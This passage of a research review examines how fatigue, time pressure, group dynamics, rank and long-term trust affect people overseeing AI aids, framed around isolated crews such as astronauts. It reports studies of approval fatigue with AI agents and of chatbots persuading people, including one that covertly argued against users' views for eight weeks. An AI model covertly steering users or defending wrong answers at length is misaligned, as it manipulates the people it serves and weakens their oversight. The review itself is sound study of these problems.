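The sleepy students checked more. They opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6. They also seemed to make fewer errors. Of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis during the day, seven accepted it, compared with one of the 16 given it at night. The difference in errors is fragile because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and one more error at night would have raised that figure to 11%.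 The increase in checking is better established because each student handled many faults.

Taking extra care at night led the students to report more effort and slowed their responses to a side task, confirming a radio link. For the last 40 minutes of each session, they worked without the aid. Students whose aid had been carrying out the repairs then took considerably longer to identify faults at night than during the day, while those whose aid had only diagnosed faults showed no such difference. The more automated aid had kept tired students performing at their daytime level while it was available, but it left them less prepared to work without it.

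So tired people may keep doing the task they consider most important well and do worse on others. An astronaut woken at three in the morning by a scrubber alarm might check the scrubber carefully and overlook a problem elsewhere.

Greater care does not always lead to the right answer. The NASA-funded study *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, tested 49 people on the same life-support simulation at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, without keeping them awake beforehand. The morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to investigate the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken when its advice was correct, while the afternoon group did not. Yet both groups did about equally badly. Across the two, 89% of repairs were correct when the advice was right and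 17% when it was wrong. On the next fault they had no aid, and 66% of their repairs were correct, although the earlier failure had probably made them more cautious.

Training may explain why the Berlin students were better at resisting bad advice. They practised for four hours and had to pass a test, whereas the participants in the study by Clegg and colleagues spent 30 to 40 minutes on a slide presentation. If so, fatigue made people in both experiments more willing to check, but only the better-trained ones knew how to act on what they found.

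Tiredness does more harm to simple watching. In a separate set of tasks, people noticed a red light 85% of the times it came on in the afternoon, but only 64% early in the morning. The drop appeared only when they were also doing a difficult tracking task. Clegg and colleagues also cite their own analysis of earlier experiments, which found that lost sleep harms simple reaction and monitoring tasks more than complex ones, and that working at night triples the harm.

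These results suggest that tired supervisors may make more omission errors even while making fewer commission errors. Neither life-support experiment could test whether omission errors increase, because an alarm sounded for every fault. When an AI misses a fault, no alarm sounds, and tired people seem least able to catch that kind of error.

The compensation may also fail when people stay awake longer. *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* describes a test of 26 adults, 13 of whom went 62 hours without sleep. Sleep loss made it harder for them to adapt to new information when the situation changed. The test included no automated aid, but a supervisor needs to adapt in a similar way when an AI makes its first mistake after a long run of correct answers.

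The most recent of these experiments, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), tested people trained for the job. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues kept 36 active-duty US military personnel awake for more than 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the seabed for threats in four sessions of up to three hours. In three of the sessions, an aid circled possible targets, but it missed some and also circled harmless objects. With the aid, the participants were as accurate on the second morning as they had been when alert, although they accepted about a quarter of its false cues.

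Over the 24 hours, participants' trust in the aid fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the aid had protected accuracy, because nobody worked without it while tired. Repeated false cues, rather than fatigue, might explain the fall in trust. If confidence does become less informative in tired people, an exhausted crew will find it harder to settle a disagreement by asking who is more certain.

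### Time pressure and requests for approval

Time pressure can make people's errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. In both rounds, the experts had limited time for half the images.

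The AI generally improved the estimates, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing its advice. These switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Someone who first estimated 40%, saw the AI suggest 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. When the advice was wrong, the larger shift took them further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

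Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes the evidence for this effect as robust. Its test of a new measure of reliance assumes the effect, since people with one hour for a coding task should score higher than those with four. Rosbach and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and point to an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical.

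AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, add another burden by repeatedly asking for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that prolonged use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and includes no new experiment.

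Software practitioners described something similar in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), reporting that time pressure, fatigue or too much information had led them to stop reviewing what their agents were doing. People may therefore keep approving an agent's actions out of habit or a need to keep moving, even if they have not come to trust it more. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) put finishing the task ahead of understanding the AI's work when time was short, and some of their accounts indicated that they had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. Both papers rely on self-reports, but their findings contrast with the Berlin experiment, in which tired students checked more.

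The effort a check takes could explain the difference. In the life-support simulation, confirming a diagnosis took a few clicks and about 20 seconds, whereas reviewing an agent's work can mean reading pages of reasoning and code. Fatigue might make people more careful when checks are easy and less careful when they are laborious. An experiment could test this by keeping the task the same and varying only the length of each check. A crew would face both kinds of check, because reading a second carbon dioxide sensor takes a moment, while reviewing a repair procedure the AI has just written takes much longer.

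### From an hour in the laboratory to months in a crew

Students with an hour's experience may not represent astronauts well, but expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

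Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, while an isolated crew might see hundreds of correct outputs before a serious error. The students therefore had far more reminders to stay alert than a crew would get. But they also had much less reason to care, because missing a gauge had no consequences for them, whereas a missed fault could kill an astronaut. The frequent failures would make the students more vigilant than a crew and the low stakes would make them less so, and we can't tell from an hour-long experiment which effect is stronger.

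Laboratory fatigue also differs from a crew's fatigue. The experiments deprived people of sleep for one night or a few, and they could recover afterwards. Isolated crews may sleep badly for months, which measurements at polar stations and on simulated missions can show more directly. A person who makes a special effort to check carefully after one bad night may not be able to keep it up all winter. Manual skill could also decline much further than it did in Berlin, where the students had worked with the aid for only two hours before losing the aid.

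Software reviewers offer some evidence of how practised supervisors change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Over up to seven months, the 400 reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews, and the reviewers who became more approving tended to be those who commented less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

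The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to growing backlogs. They think habit under a heavier workload most likely explains the reduced scrutiny. But they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved over those months, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified.

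## Experiments on crews, rank and pressure to agree

An isolated crew rarely has to leave one tired person alone with the AI, because somebody else is awake or can be woken. Experiments with pairs and larger groups give less support than one might expect for the idea that a second person will catch what the first one misses.

### Whether a second person catches more

A follow-up to Skitka's single-person experiment put 144 students in the same simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

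Skitka found no significant difference between the pairs and people working alone, either in events missed or in wrong instructions followed. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If partners had missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but could easily have failed to detect one of half an event. The share of misses with a common cause was probably much higher among these pairs than the fifth assumed in the earlier model of shared blind spots.

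The experiment recorded only which buttons the pilot pressed. Some co-pilots may have noticed a wrong instruction and said nothing, or said something and been ignored, so the result does not show which of the five steps of an override failed.

Training helped more than having a crewmate did. Students taught only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those taught that they must check followed 3.31. A third group, who heard an explanation of automation bias and the two kinds of error it produces, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no detectable effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick stress that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check. When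 the aid misses an event, nothing prompts a check, and people notice the event only if they were already looking.

NASA ran a companion study with professional pilots in two-person crews, and automation bias persisted there too. No pilot flew alone, so the study cannot show whether a crew of two was any better than one pilot.

### Two people looking at the same thing

Eye-tracking suggests one reason a second person can add so little. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) recorded where 17 Boeing 737 crews looked during simulated arrivals at Heathrow. When flying by hand, the flying pilot spent 213 of the 375 seconds analysed looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. With the autopilot on, this fell to 48 seconds.

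The monitoring pilot also watched the attitude indicator less, for 40 seconds instead of 58, rather than watching it more to compensate. The crew's combined time on it dropped from 271 to 88 seconds. Both pilots moved their attention to the navigation display.

Neither pilot was idle. Jarvis suggests that pilots learn from experience that the attitude indicator seldom shows anything unexpected under autopilot, and he thinks it is unrealistic for official advice to tell them to watch it as closely as in manual flight. Members of an isolated crew who have used the same AI for months will have had the same experience of it, and may have learned to neglect the same readings. Two people might do better by agreeing who watches which readings, although Jarvis did not test this.

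### Who feels responsible

A second person can also make the first one less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others share the duty. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. People can also feel that part of the responsibility has passed to an automated aid. In Skitka's single-person study, the students who felt this way followed more of the aid's wrong instructions.

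Making people accountable does not always reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier flight simulation in which making participants responsible for overall performance or for accuracy reduced the bias. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots the same sort of responsibility, it made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not prove that making pilots feel accountable would improve their checking.

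Pilots in the same study also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had never appeared. Such a false memory could mislead a whole crew. If one of four astronauts mistakenly reports that the second sensor agreed with the AI, the other three have little reason to check it again.

In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Warning them that the system could make errors increased checking, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not. Together with Skitka's training result, this suggests telling crews how their AI fails instead of reminding them of their responsibility, which astronauts whose lives depend on the scrubber probably feel already.

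### Groupthink and its critics

Even when someone has noticed an error, the crew may not want to hear about it. Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), mainly from case studies of American foreign policy, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He held that a close-knit group is at risk when it is cut off from outside opinion, its members have similar backgrounds, it has no set method for weighing options, and its leader announces a preference early. Stress raises the risk, especially when nobody expects to find anything better than the leader's proposal. An isolated crew meets several of these conditions from the start.

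Janis listed eight symptoms. A group may feel invulnerable, for example, or explain away warnings. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take others' silence for agreement. They put pressure on anyone who objects, and some act as "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome facts. The group then considers few alternatives, does not examine the risks of its favoured option, and makes no plan in case it fails. In the scrubber example, the crew would shut the machine down without asking what would happen if the sensor was at fault.

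Experiments support Janis's theory much better on leadership than on cohesion. Flowers (1977) trained some team leaders to promote their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but cohesion made no difference. Leana (1985) also found that directive leaders narrowed the discussion. However, members of cohesive teams held back less information than members of loosely connected ones, which is the opposite of what Janis predicted.

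Cohesion alone does not seem to harm decisions. Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled the experiments and found that the effect depends on what holds the group together. Groups whose members liked one another tended to decide worse, while groups committed to the task decided better. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) produced poor decisions by combining cohesion with a threat to the group's image of itself. On this evidence, a crew that works well together is less likely to decide badly than a crew that avoids quarrels because they would do too much harm. However, members of the laboratory groups had usually known one another for only an hour, or for a few months at university, and could go home afterwards.

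Aldag and Fuller (1993) argued that support for Janis's theory came largely from decisions already known to have ended badly, that researchers had read the symptoms into them afterwards, and that hardly anyone had tested the whole model. Baron (2005) accepted that people censor themselves and press others to agree, but argued that too many groups do this for Janis's special conditions to be necessary. If Baron is right, choosing a crew that isn't too close would offer little protection. Asking the commander to speak last would still be worthwhile, because the effect of directive leaders doesn't depend on the rest of the theory.

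Groups also tend to neglect facts that only some members know, and the experimental support for this is firmer. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each member holds some facts that the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 25 years of such experiments and found that groups talked mostly about what everybody already knew. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full set of facts. On a crew of four astronauts, the engineer may be the only one who remembers how a sensor behaved last month. An AI that shows its diagnosis to all four adds to what everybody knows, and so may make them less likely to discuss the engineer's observation.

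### Junior officers and captains

Aviation has the most evidence on how rank affects speaking up. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. It found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of them. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, so the person who should have spoken up was usually the junior one.

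These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Jarvis points out that investigators had no record of where the pilots were looking, and inferred poor monitoring because the crew had missed something. The review also did not compare these flights with ones that landed safely, on which monitoring may often have been just as poor. Captains may also take the controls more often when conditions are difficult.

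A simulator experiment by Harper and colleagues (1971) tested rank more directly. Captains secretly agreed to feign subtle incapacitation during the approach to landing. In about a quarter of the flights, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer had not taken over. Airline crew members told Bienefeld and Grote (2012) that they had stayed silent about half the times they thought they should speak up. Captains stayed silent least often, and fear of damaging relationships was among the main reasons crew members gave for their silence. That fear could be stronger on a polar station or a spacecraft than on an airliner, where the crew may part after a few days.

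Living together may also make it easier for crew members to speak up. In a NASA simulator study, Foushee and colleagues (1986) compared crews fresh from time off with crews who had just finished several days of duty. The crews coming off duty were more tired but performed better, apparently because their members had recently flown together. They had worked together for only a few days, though, so the study cannot show the effect of sharing a cabin for five months.

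Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which encourages them to ask for and use their colleagues' knowledge. Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA describe how this training began after a series of accidents blamed on crews, then spread to cabin staff, ground staff and medicine. A first officer who has practised contradicting a captain should find it easier to do so in an emergency. To override an AI, however, a junior astronaut may have to contradict a commander who is repeating what the AI said, which takes an argument against the AI as well as the confidence to speak.

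### Groups that share one AI

Groups often outperform individuals, which seems hard to reconcile with the results from Skitka's pairs. Laughlin and colleagues (2006) found that in a code-breaking task, groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working separately. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals. In tasks like this, one person can demonstrate the right answer and the others will recognise it. Crews watching gauges don't get this benefit when everyone misses an event, because they can't discuss something nobody has seen.

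*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* reviews comparisons of groups with individuals and finds mixed results. According to Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), which does better depends on how complex the task is, how much the members differ in ability, and how well people's confidence reflects their accuracy. Smith and colleagues' all-night experiment suggested that fatigue can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

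Chiang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 326 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and could see the predictions of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used by US courts. Some decided alone and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. The groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. When groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same.

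This may have happened because, in the chat logs, groups used the program's answer as a starting point and let it break the tie when members disagreed. A crew of four can split two against two over whether the AI is wrong, and if the AI breaks that tie, its recommendation always stands. Groups whose members had different styles of thinking relied on the program less but were no more accurate.

In a smaller experiment, groups relied on AI less than individuals did. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six teams of four. A simulated chatbot answered the first nine puzzles correctly but got six of the remaining ten wrong. The AI improved results for both individuals and teams, but discussion with other people improved them more.

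Six teams are too few to settle the matter, and two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The students solved logic puzzles, whose answers one student can prove to another, while Chiang's participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, which nobody can prove in a chatroom. The students also had to write down their own answers before they talked or saw the chatbot's, while Chiang's participants saw the program's prediction from the start. A crew can easily copy the students' procedure by having each person record a diagnosis before anyone opens the AI's. An experiment that varied only this step would show whether it helps.

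Simulating crews with language models would be cheaper than recruiting people, but it could overstate how readily crews agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of language models agree more than the people they imitate.

Some researchers want software to raise the objections that group members don't. Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, study a language model that argues the other side while a group decides with AI help. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a similar system to strengthen the views of outnumbered members, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) applies the idea to groups with unequal power. An AI that voices a junior member's doubt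 could spare that person the commander's irritation, but in a crew of four, everyone would probably guess whose doubt it was. And if the devil's advocate runs on the same model as the system that made the diagnosis, it may make the same error.

### When several AIs agree

A crew might instead consult several AI systems and compare their answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this on 348 people, each working alone. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Each system was right in 70% of cases, and participants' first answers were right in 64%.

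In two of the three tasks, advice from three AI systems helped participants more than advice from one. In the income task, accuracy rose from about 71% with one system to 74% with three. Five systems helped no more than three. How participants used advice from three systems depended heavily on whether the systems agreed.

| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept it when two were wrong | Switched to a right answer when all three AIs were right | Switched when two were right |
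|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting system made people far more likely to keep a correct answer but less willing to accept good advice. When participants initially disagreed with the majority of the panel, dissent did not improve their final accuracy, which was 47–51% with a divided panel and 53–57% with a unanimous one. With five systems, one dissenter also weakened the majority's influence in two of the tasks, but a three-to-two split mostly confused people.

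Tsuchiya and Baba let agreement arise naturally instead of assigning it, so the unanimous cases differed from the divided ones. A case that all three systems got wrong probably misled people too, and those who had answered it correctly may have been guessing. The table may therefore exaggerate how much the agreement itself changed people's minds. The direction of the effect fits the earlier finding in *AI, Take the Wheel* that advisers misled teams more often when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer.

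Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three systems are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will be right in about 93% of the cases where they agree on a yes-or-no question. Three copies of one model would always agree and still be right only 70% of the time. The participants saw systems that differed from one another, but on a spacecraft with limited computing power, the diagnostic tool, the medical assistant and the procedure writer might all run on a single model. Their agreement would then give the crew almost no extra evidence.

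### An AI with rank or expertise

People also react to the AI's own status. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, recruited 32 people for a simple air traffic control game and analysed the results of 31. Each participant held a rank of two stars and worked with AI teammates of one, two or three stars, some with a human face and voice and some without. All the teammates made errors at the same rate.

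Participants accepted advice from one-star teammates more readily than from three-star ones. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high, which would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to 28%. When missions went badly, participants blamed the human-like three-star teammate more than the human-like one-star teammate, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. Some said they had expected more of a higher rank.

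The finding about rank is shaky. Participants did not see the three-star teammates as more leader-like than the one-star ones, so the stars may not have conveyed rank at all, and Gall and Stanton urge caution. Their trust analysis also appears to treat about 8,200 decisions by 31 people as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The participants came from a Facebook advertisement and mostly disliked hierarchy, so a submarine crew might respond quite differently to three stars.

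An AI aboard a spacecraft can't give the commander orders, but it may know more about the scrubber than anyone the crew can reach. Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that a reputation for expertise gives an AI strong influence. Participants relied on the AIs most in the income task, where they also rated them most intelligent. In two of the six groups that saw several AIs, participants who thought the systems were cleverer than themselves switched to the majority's answer more often. But such a reputation does not guarantee deference. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people usually kept their wrong answers when an AI correctly contradicted them.

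When the commander accepts the AI's diagnosis, the AI's expertise and the commander's rank could reinforce each other. If the AI instead supports a junior member's view, that person could gain the ally a lone dissenter usually lacks, and a commander who rejected the AI's advice would have to explain why. No experiment has yet compared these cases. An experiment could give real crews a mix of right and wrong AI diagnoses, with a commander who secretly follows a script and backs the AI in half of the cases. Comparing how many wrong diagnoses juniors challenged in each half would show how much the commander's support adds to the AI's own authority.

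## Studies of trust in AI over weeks and months

The experiments on crews and rank were short, and most participants had never used the AI before. An isolated crew might have used the same system for months before a dangerous fault occurred. The drift model predicts that the crew would by then trust the AI more and check it less, because errors that nobody looks for are mistaken for successes. Few studies can test this. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures trust and reliance immediately after a single session. The longer studies followed students, logistics staff and paid volunteers for between five days and several years.

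### Whether trust grows with use

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. After an 80-minute class with demonstrations and a short exercise, 49.3% said their trust had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. The students then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a large program. Afterward, 39.4% (28 students) reported a rise in trust and 36.6% (26 students) reported a fall.

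The students' average trust ratings barely changed. Agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 out of 5 before the class to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, and neither change was statistically significant. Over the ten days, students came to agree more that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's, but more than a third remarked that only a competent programmer could use it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the project was hard enough for students to see both impressive successes and outright failures.

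A crew has few members, so the differences between them matter more to it than the average. If each of four astronauts had an independent 36.6% chance of losing trust in the AI, at least one would lose it in 84% of crews. That person might keep checking the AI after the others had stopped. But crewmates also share their experiences of the AI, and in Biswas's simulation such sharing made levels of trust converge.

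In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid a much larger group to use it for four weeks before their main experiment. Average trust in it also rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The main experiment admitted only people who had used the chatbot enough, so some who disliked it may already have left. Shah and colleagues likewise analysed only students who answered all three surveys. A crew member who came to distrust the ship's AI couldn't leave, and studies that may have lost their dissatisfied users are poor evidence of what that person would do.

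The longest experience with a single system comes from logistics. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts could clearly identify its flaws but had still come to trust it. Inconsistency disrupted their trust, as did frequent attempts to improve the system, which left them less able to understand and control it. Interviews rely on memory and cannot show how fast trust grew, but these suggest that an update halfway through a mission could leave the crew with a poorer understanding of the AI, even if the new version were better.

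The logistics experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. A commander might do the same with an AI's work schedule that is efficient but would exhaust someone. It would be a mistake to count this as a failure of trust, because the commander accepts the AI's calculation but also cares about that person's well-being, which the calculation left out.

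### Stated trust, reliance and checking

A person can say they trust an AI, act on its advice, and still check it. Questionnaires measure stated trust, people's decisions show reliance, and measuring how often people check requires a record of what they looked at. Researchers often call all three trust, which makes their findings look more contradictory than they are. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature, avoids this confusion. Its 63 participants rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 3.02 out of 5 on average, but the study does not treat this rating as evidence that anyone would skip a check.

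People can come to rely on AI more while growing less confident that they can check its answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. By the third survey, 73.9% used AI for difficult problems, while confidence in being able to verify its answers had fallen to 68.1%.

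These figures are too weak to establish a trend. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, some people dropped out and others joined, and there was no comparison group. The 73.9% is 17 of 23 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 87%. The pattern is still worth testing in a crew because, if it holds, people rely on the AI most for the problems where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

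Whether people who trust AI more also check it less depends partly on how researchers measure checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. They did better than less trusting participants when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

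*Verification Without Distrust* found no link between trust and checking among 153 frequent chatbot users (correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). However, this was a one-off survey with a single question asking people whether they double-checked. Excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question changed the correlation to −0.12 (interval −0.28 to 0.04), which is compatible with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less.

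The browser records are better evidence of what people do, but they don't prove that trust reduces checking. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just looked something up and found a chatbot's mistake. The records also support the idea that checking is a habit. Eighty-two participants consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others.

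Participants were about as likely to check other sources when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which search results were misleading. A crew could have a similar problem if its second sensor had the same fault as the first, and frequent checks would then give it false reassurance.

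If checking is mostly a habit, a crew's habits at launch might matter more than small changes in its trust later. But habits can weaken. The software reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved more and commented less over several months. De Jong warns that prompts designed to make people think for themselves may also become less effective, as users learn to respond to the prompt without thinking about the AI's answer. Nobody has recorded trust, reliance and checking together in the same people for months, so we don't know which changes first.

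### How people respond to an error

Trust drift would do less harm if one visible mistake corrected it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks with an AI's help, covering grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated the chance that it would be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases.

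On average, people adjusted their estimates about half as much as ideal statistical reasoning would require, but when they did change an estimate, they changed it by nearly the ideal amount. Surprising results made a change more likely, while a high existing rating of the AI made one less likely, so the two effects oppose each other when a trusted system first fails. People who never changed their estimates ended each kind of task with an average error of about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for everyone else.

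An unchanged estimate does not always mean that someone has failed to learn. People may round their answers, or not bother to move a slider for a small change of mind. After a long run of successes, the ideal change is itself very small. The benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use treats a person's initial opinion as if it rested on *S* earlier observations. If the person expects the AI to be right with probability *p*, and then sees it succeed *c* times and fail *f* times, the new estimate should be

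(*Sp* + *c*)/(*S* + *c* + *f*).

With *S* = 10 and *p* = 0.9, one failure should lower the estimate from 90% to 82%. After 100 successes, the estimate rises to 99.1%, and one failure should then lower it only to 98.2%. A crew whose trust barely falls after one error in months of good service may therefore be reasoning correctly, provided that the error was on the same kind of task as the successes. A hundred correct diagnoses of stuck valves are weak evidence of how well the AI will diagnose a fault it has never encountered. The crew should keep a separate estimate for unfamiliar faults and lower it sharply after one failure.

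Other research finds that people overreact to an AI's errors. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compared how managers treat sales forecasts from AI and from traditional models that perform identically. When the AI did badly, the managers adjusted its forecasts more. This study measured an action, changing a forecast, whereas the slider study measured a stated belief. An astronaut might take over a task after the AI makes a mistake but still rate the AI as highly as before.

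People in both studies also received clear information about how the AI had performed. A crew that rarely checked the AI's performance would lack this information, so its beliefs would probably change even more slowly than those of participants in the experiment.

### An AI that argues back

The aids in the older experiments announced a fault or recommended an action, and could do nothing more if the person ignored them. A conversational AI can keep answering the engineer's objections. This could help the crew when the AI is right, since people often reject correct advice. When the AI is wrong, the engineer has to notice the problem and then win an argument with the AI.

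AI can be more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in all. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved views by 4.6 points more (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). The fourth experiment measured real donations to a charity, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

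Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

An engineer with 30 minutes to save the scrubber would be at a similar disadvantage and would not have prepared. While the engineer explains one doubtful sensor reading, the AI can produce a page of reasons for its own diagnosis. But the engineer can talk, which is faster than typing, and the other astronauts know the engineer and the ship. Knowing the subject gave people some protection in the experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the less informed. The AI in the experiments was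 also instructed to persuade. A diagnostic system normally would not be, but it might still defend a wrong answer fluently and at length.

These were single conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, whereas a crew would hear the same AI every day. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to a crew's situation. After the four introductory weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 registered voters into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued the point. About 81% of participants completed the final survey.

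| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Typical number of words on the subject per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue its position. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument heard it more often but were not persuaded more, and there was no sign in the weekly surveys that the effect grew.

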